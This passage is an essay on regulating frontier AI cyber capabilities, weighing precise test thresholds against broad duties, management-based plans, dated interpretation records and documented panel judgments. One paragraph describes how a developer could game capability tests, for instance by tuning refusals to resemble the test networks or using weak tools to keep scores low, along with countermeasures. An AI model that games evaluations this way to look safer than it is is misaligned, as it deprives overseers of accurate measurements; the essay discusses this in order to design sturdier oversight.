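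This is a serious problem for cyber tests, since Astra scored 100% on a public exploit-development test. Once every new model exceeds a limit, the test no longer distinguishes between them. The draft therefore requires a review when any model reaches 80%. A company could also define the capability in its policy and list the networks in an annex, so it can replace the networks without reopening the argument about the definition.

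Companies can also game precise tests. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of how specific rules can fail. A developer could train a model on networks similar to those in the test, so that filters or refusals work well there and poorly elsewhere, or use weak tools to keep the success rate at 12%. The draft makes this harder by requiring testers to use unseen networks and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and to keep their logs. An outside body could make it harder still by holding the networks and repeating some of the tests after release. None of these measures is foolproof, but open wording has a similar problem, because a company can choose a favorable interpretation without manipulating anything.

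The more basic objection is that a test can miss the harm that matters. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. An auditor could easily check compliance, but the model could still discriminate through other variables, such as zip codes, as it could after a column for sex was deleted. Similarly, if a model failed to break into any of the draft's networks on its own, every team in the trial would agree that it was below the limit, even if it could help thousands of inexperienced criminals write convincing ransomware.

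Schuett and colleagues conclude that most requirements for frontier AI should begin as broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and become more specific as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. They would set the level of detail requirement by requirement. For example, lawmakers can already specify what information developers must report, but should leave the methods for preventing misuse fairly open.

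They also note that nuclear regulation in the United States moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules for reactors toward broader principles. Regulators began this shift in the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island.

Their advice depends on close oversight by regulators who can inspect evidence and correct a company's practices. They suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. They assume that companies' incentives don't match the public interest, and without close oversight, those companies would interpret broad principles themselves. They also assume that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. That may be true of a single regulator, but two regulators could each find the judgment easy and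 still reach opposite conclusions.

### A broad duty with minimum conditions

A company or regulator can combine the two approaches. The rule would begin with a broad duty: "Do not give anyone access to a model if its cyber capabilities create an unacceptable risk of serious harm." The draft's test, threshold and safeguards would be minimum conditions. A company that fails any of them has broken the rule, but passing them all doesn't prove it has met the broad duty. If the model stays below the 20% limit but staff discover it is very good at helping novices, the company still has to act.

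Coglianese and Crum favor a related approach called management-based regulation. The regulator requires each company to write and follow a plan for finding risks, reducing them and checking the results, but leaves much of the plan's content to the company. Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed tests fit general-purpose models badly because people use these models for so many purposes. A fixed test can still work well for a narrow task, such as AI-assisted braking in a car.

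They would also allow specific rules alongside the plan where the right response is clear. For example, a regulator might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. The company would still have to look for problems the rule doesn't cover.

An outside reviewer can sometimes find those problems by reading the plan. In 2018, an autonomous test vehicle killed a woman crossing a dark street in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor who reviewed the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the crash.

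Some evidence from other industries supports this approach. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found lower toxic air pollution in states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to adopt safety plans. But officials can measure emissions and count illnesses, so they can tell whether those plans are working. Catastrophic cyberattacks are rare, so years without one would not show that a company's plan was working.

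Requiring a plan also risks moving the vagueness from the safeguards to the plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) found the approach effective when companies differ greatly and regulators struggle to monitor results, but it also pointed to the "degree of ambiguity" over what counts as good management. Two auditors who disagree about "adequate safeguards" could disagree just as much about an "adequate plan". The minimum conditions limit this problem because both auditors would have to fail a company whose filters let through 50 of the 1,000 requests.

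The broad duty will still produce disputes that the drafters didn't foresee, so the company needs a dated record of how it settles them. An entry might read: "March 12, 2027: A customer wants to retrain our model on its own servers. We treat this as access by a selected customer because we cannot monitor the model there, so the test applies first." The entry should also name the person who decided and the phrase in question. The company then applies the same reading to later cases until it publishes a change, and it should not use a change to excuse earlier conduct.

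Courts have similar ways of keeping their interpretations consistent. He and colleagues note that American courts follow earlier rulings, and that legislators and agencies leave records of their deliberations, while the written principles that developers use to train AI models have no comparable history. If OpenAI had published a dated interpretation of its misalignment clause before it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could still have called the interpretation bad, but they could not have said that OpenAI adopted it to fit the release.

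A company could also use the record to weaken the rule gradually through convenient interpretations. Outsiders should therefore be able to see the record, with security details removed, and the six-monthly review should include someone who had no part in the decisions. If several entries concern the same phrase, the drafters should rewrite it and run another trial.

### Where to leave room for judgment

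A requirement should leave some questions to judgment. The draft has a panel decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on facts that the drafters can't list in advance, such as who will use the model and whether defenders have had time to repair known flaws. A fixed checklist would make the panel's answers more consistent but could force it to approve a release that every member thought dangerous. Judgment is also better if the only available test measures the wrong thing. But if the drafters use "adequate" only because they couldn't agree on a number, they leave the engineers to settle that disagreement.

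An auditor can review a judgment if the company has recorded how the panel reached it. The clause could require that:

- the panel answers a specific question, such as "Would this release make a successful attack on a hospital or power company substantially more likely?"
- each member writes a verdict and an estimate of the probability before the discussion, and the company keeps both
- the final decision lists the evidence on each side, any dissent, and what new fact would change the result
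- the release waits if the panel can't decide by the deadline

"Substantially" is still vague, so members would probably split over it in the trial, and their separate verdicts would show this. If three members estimate the increase in risk at 1% and two at 30%, they disagree about the facts and should look for better evidence. If all five estimate it at about 10% but still disagree on whether the release is acceptable, more cyber testing won't help. Someone with the authority to set the company's tolerance for risk has to decide.

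The company could also occasionally give a file to a second panel, with the first panel's decision removed. Across a dozen files, the company would learn how much its release decisions depend on who is on the panel, though a different verdict on one file wouldn't prove that the first panel was wrong.
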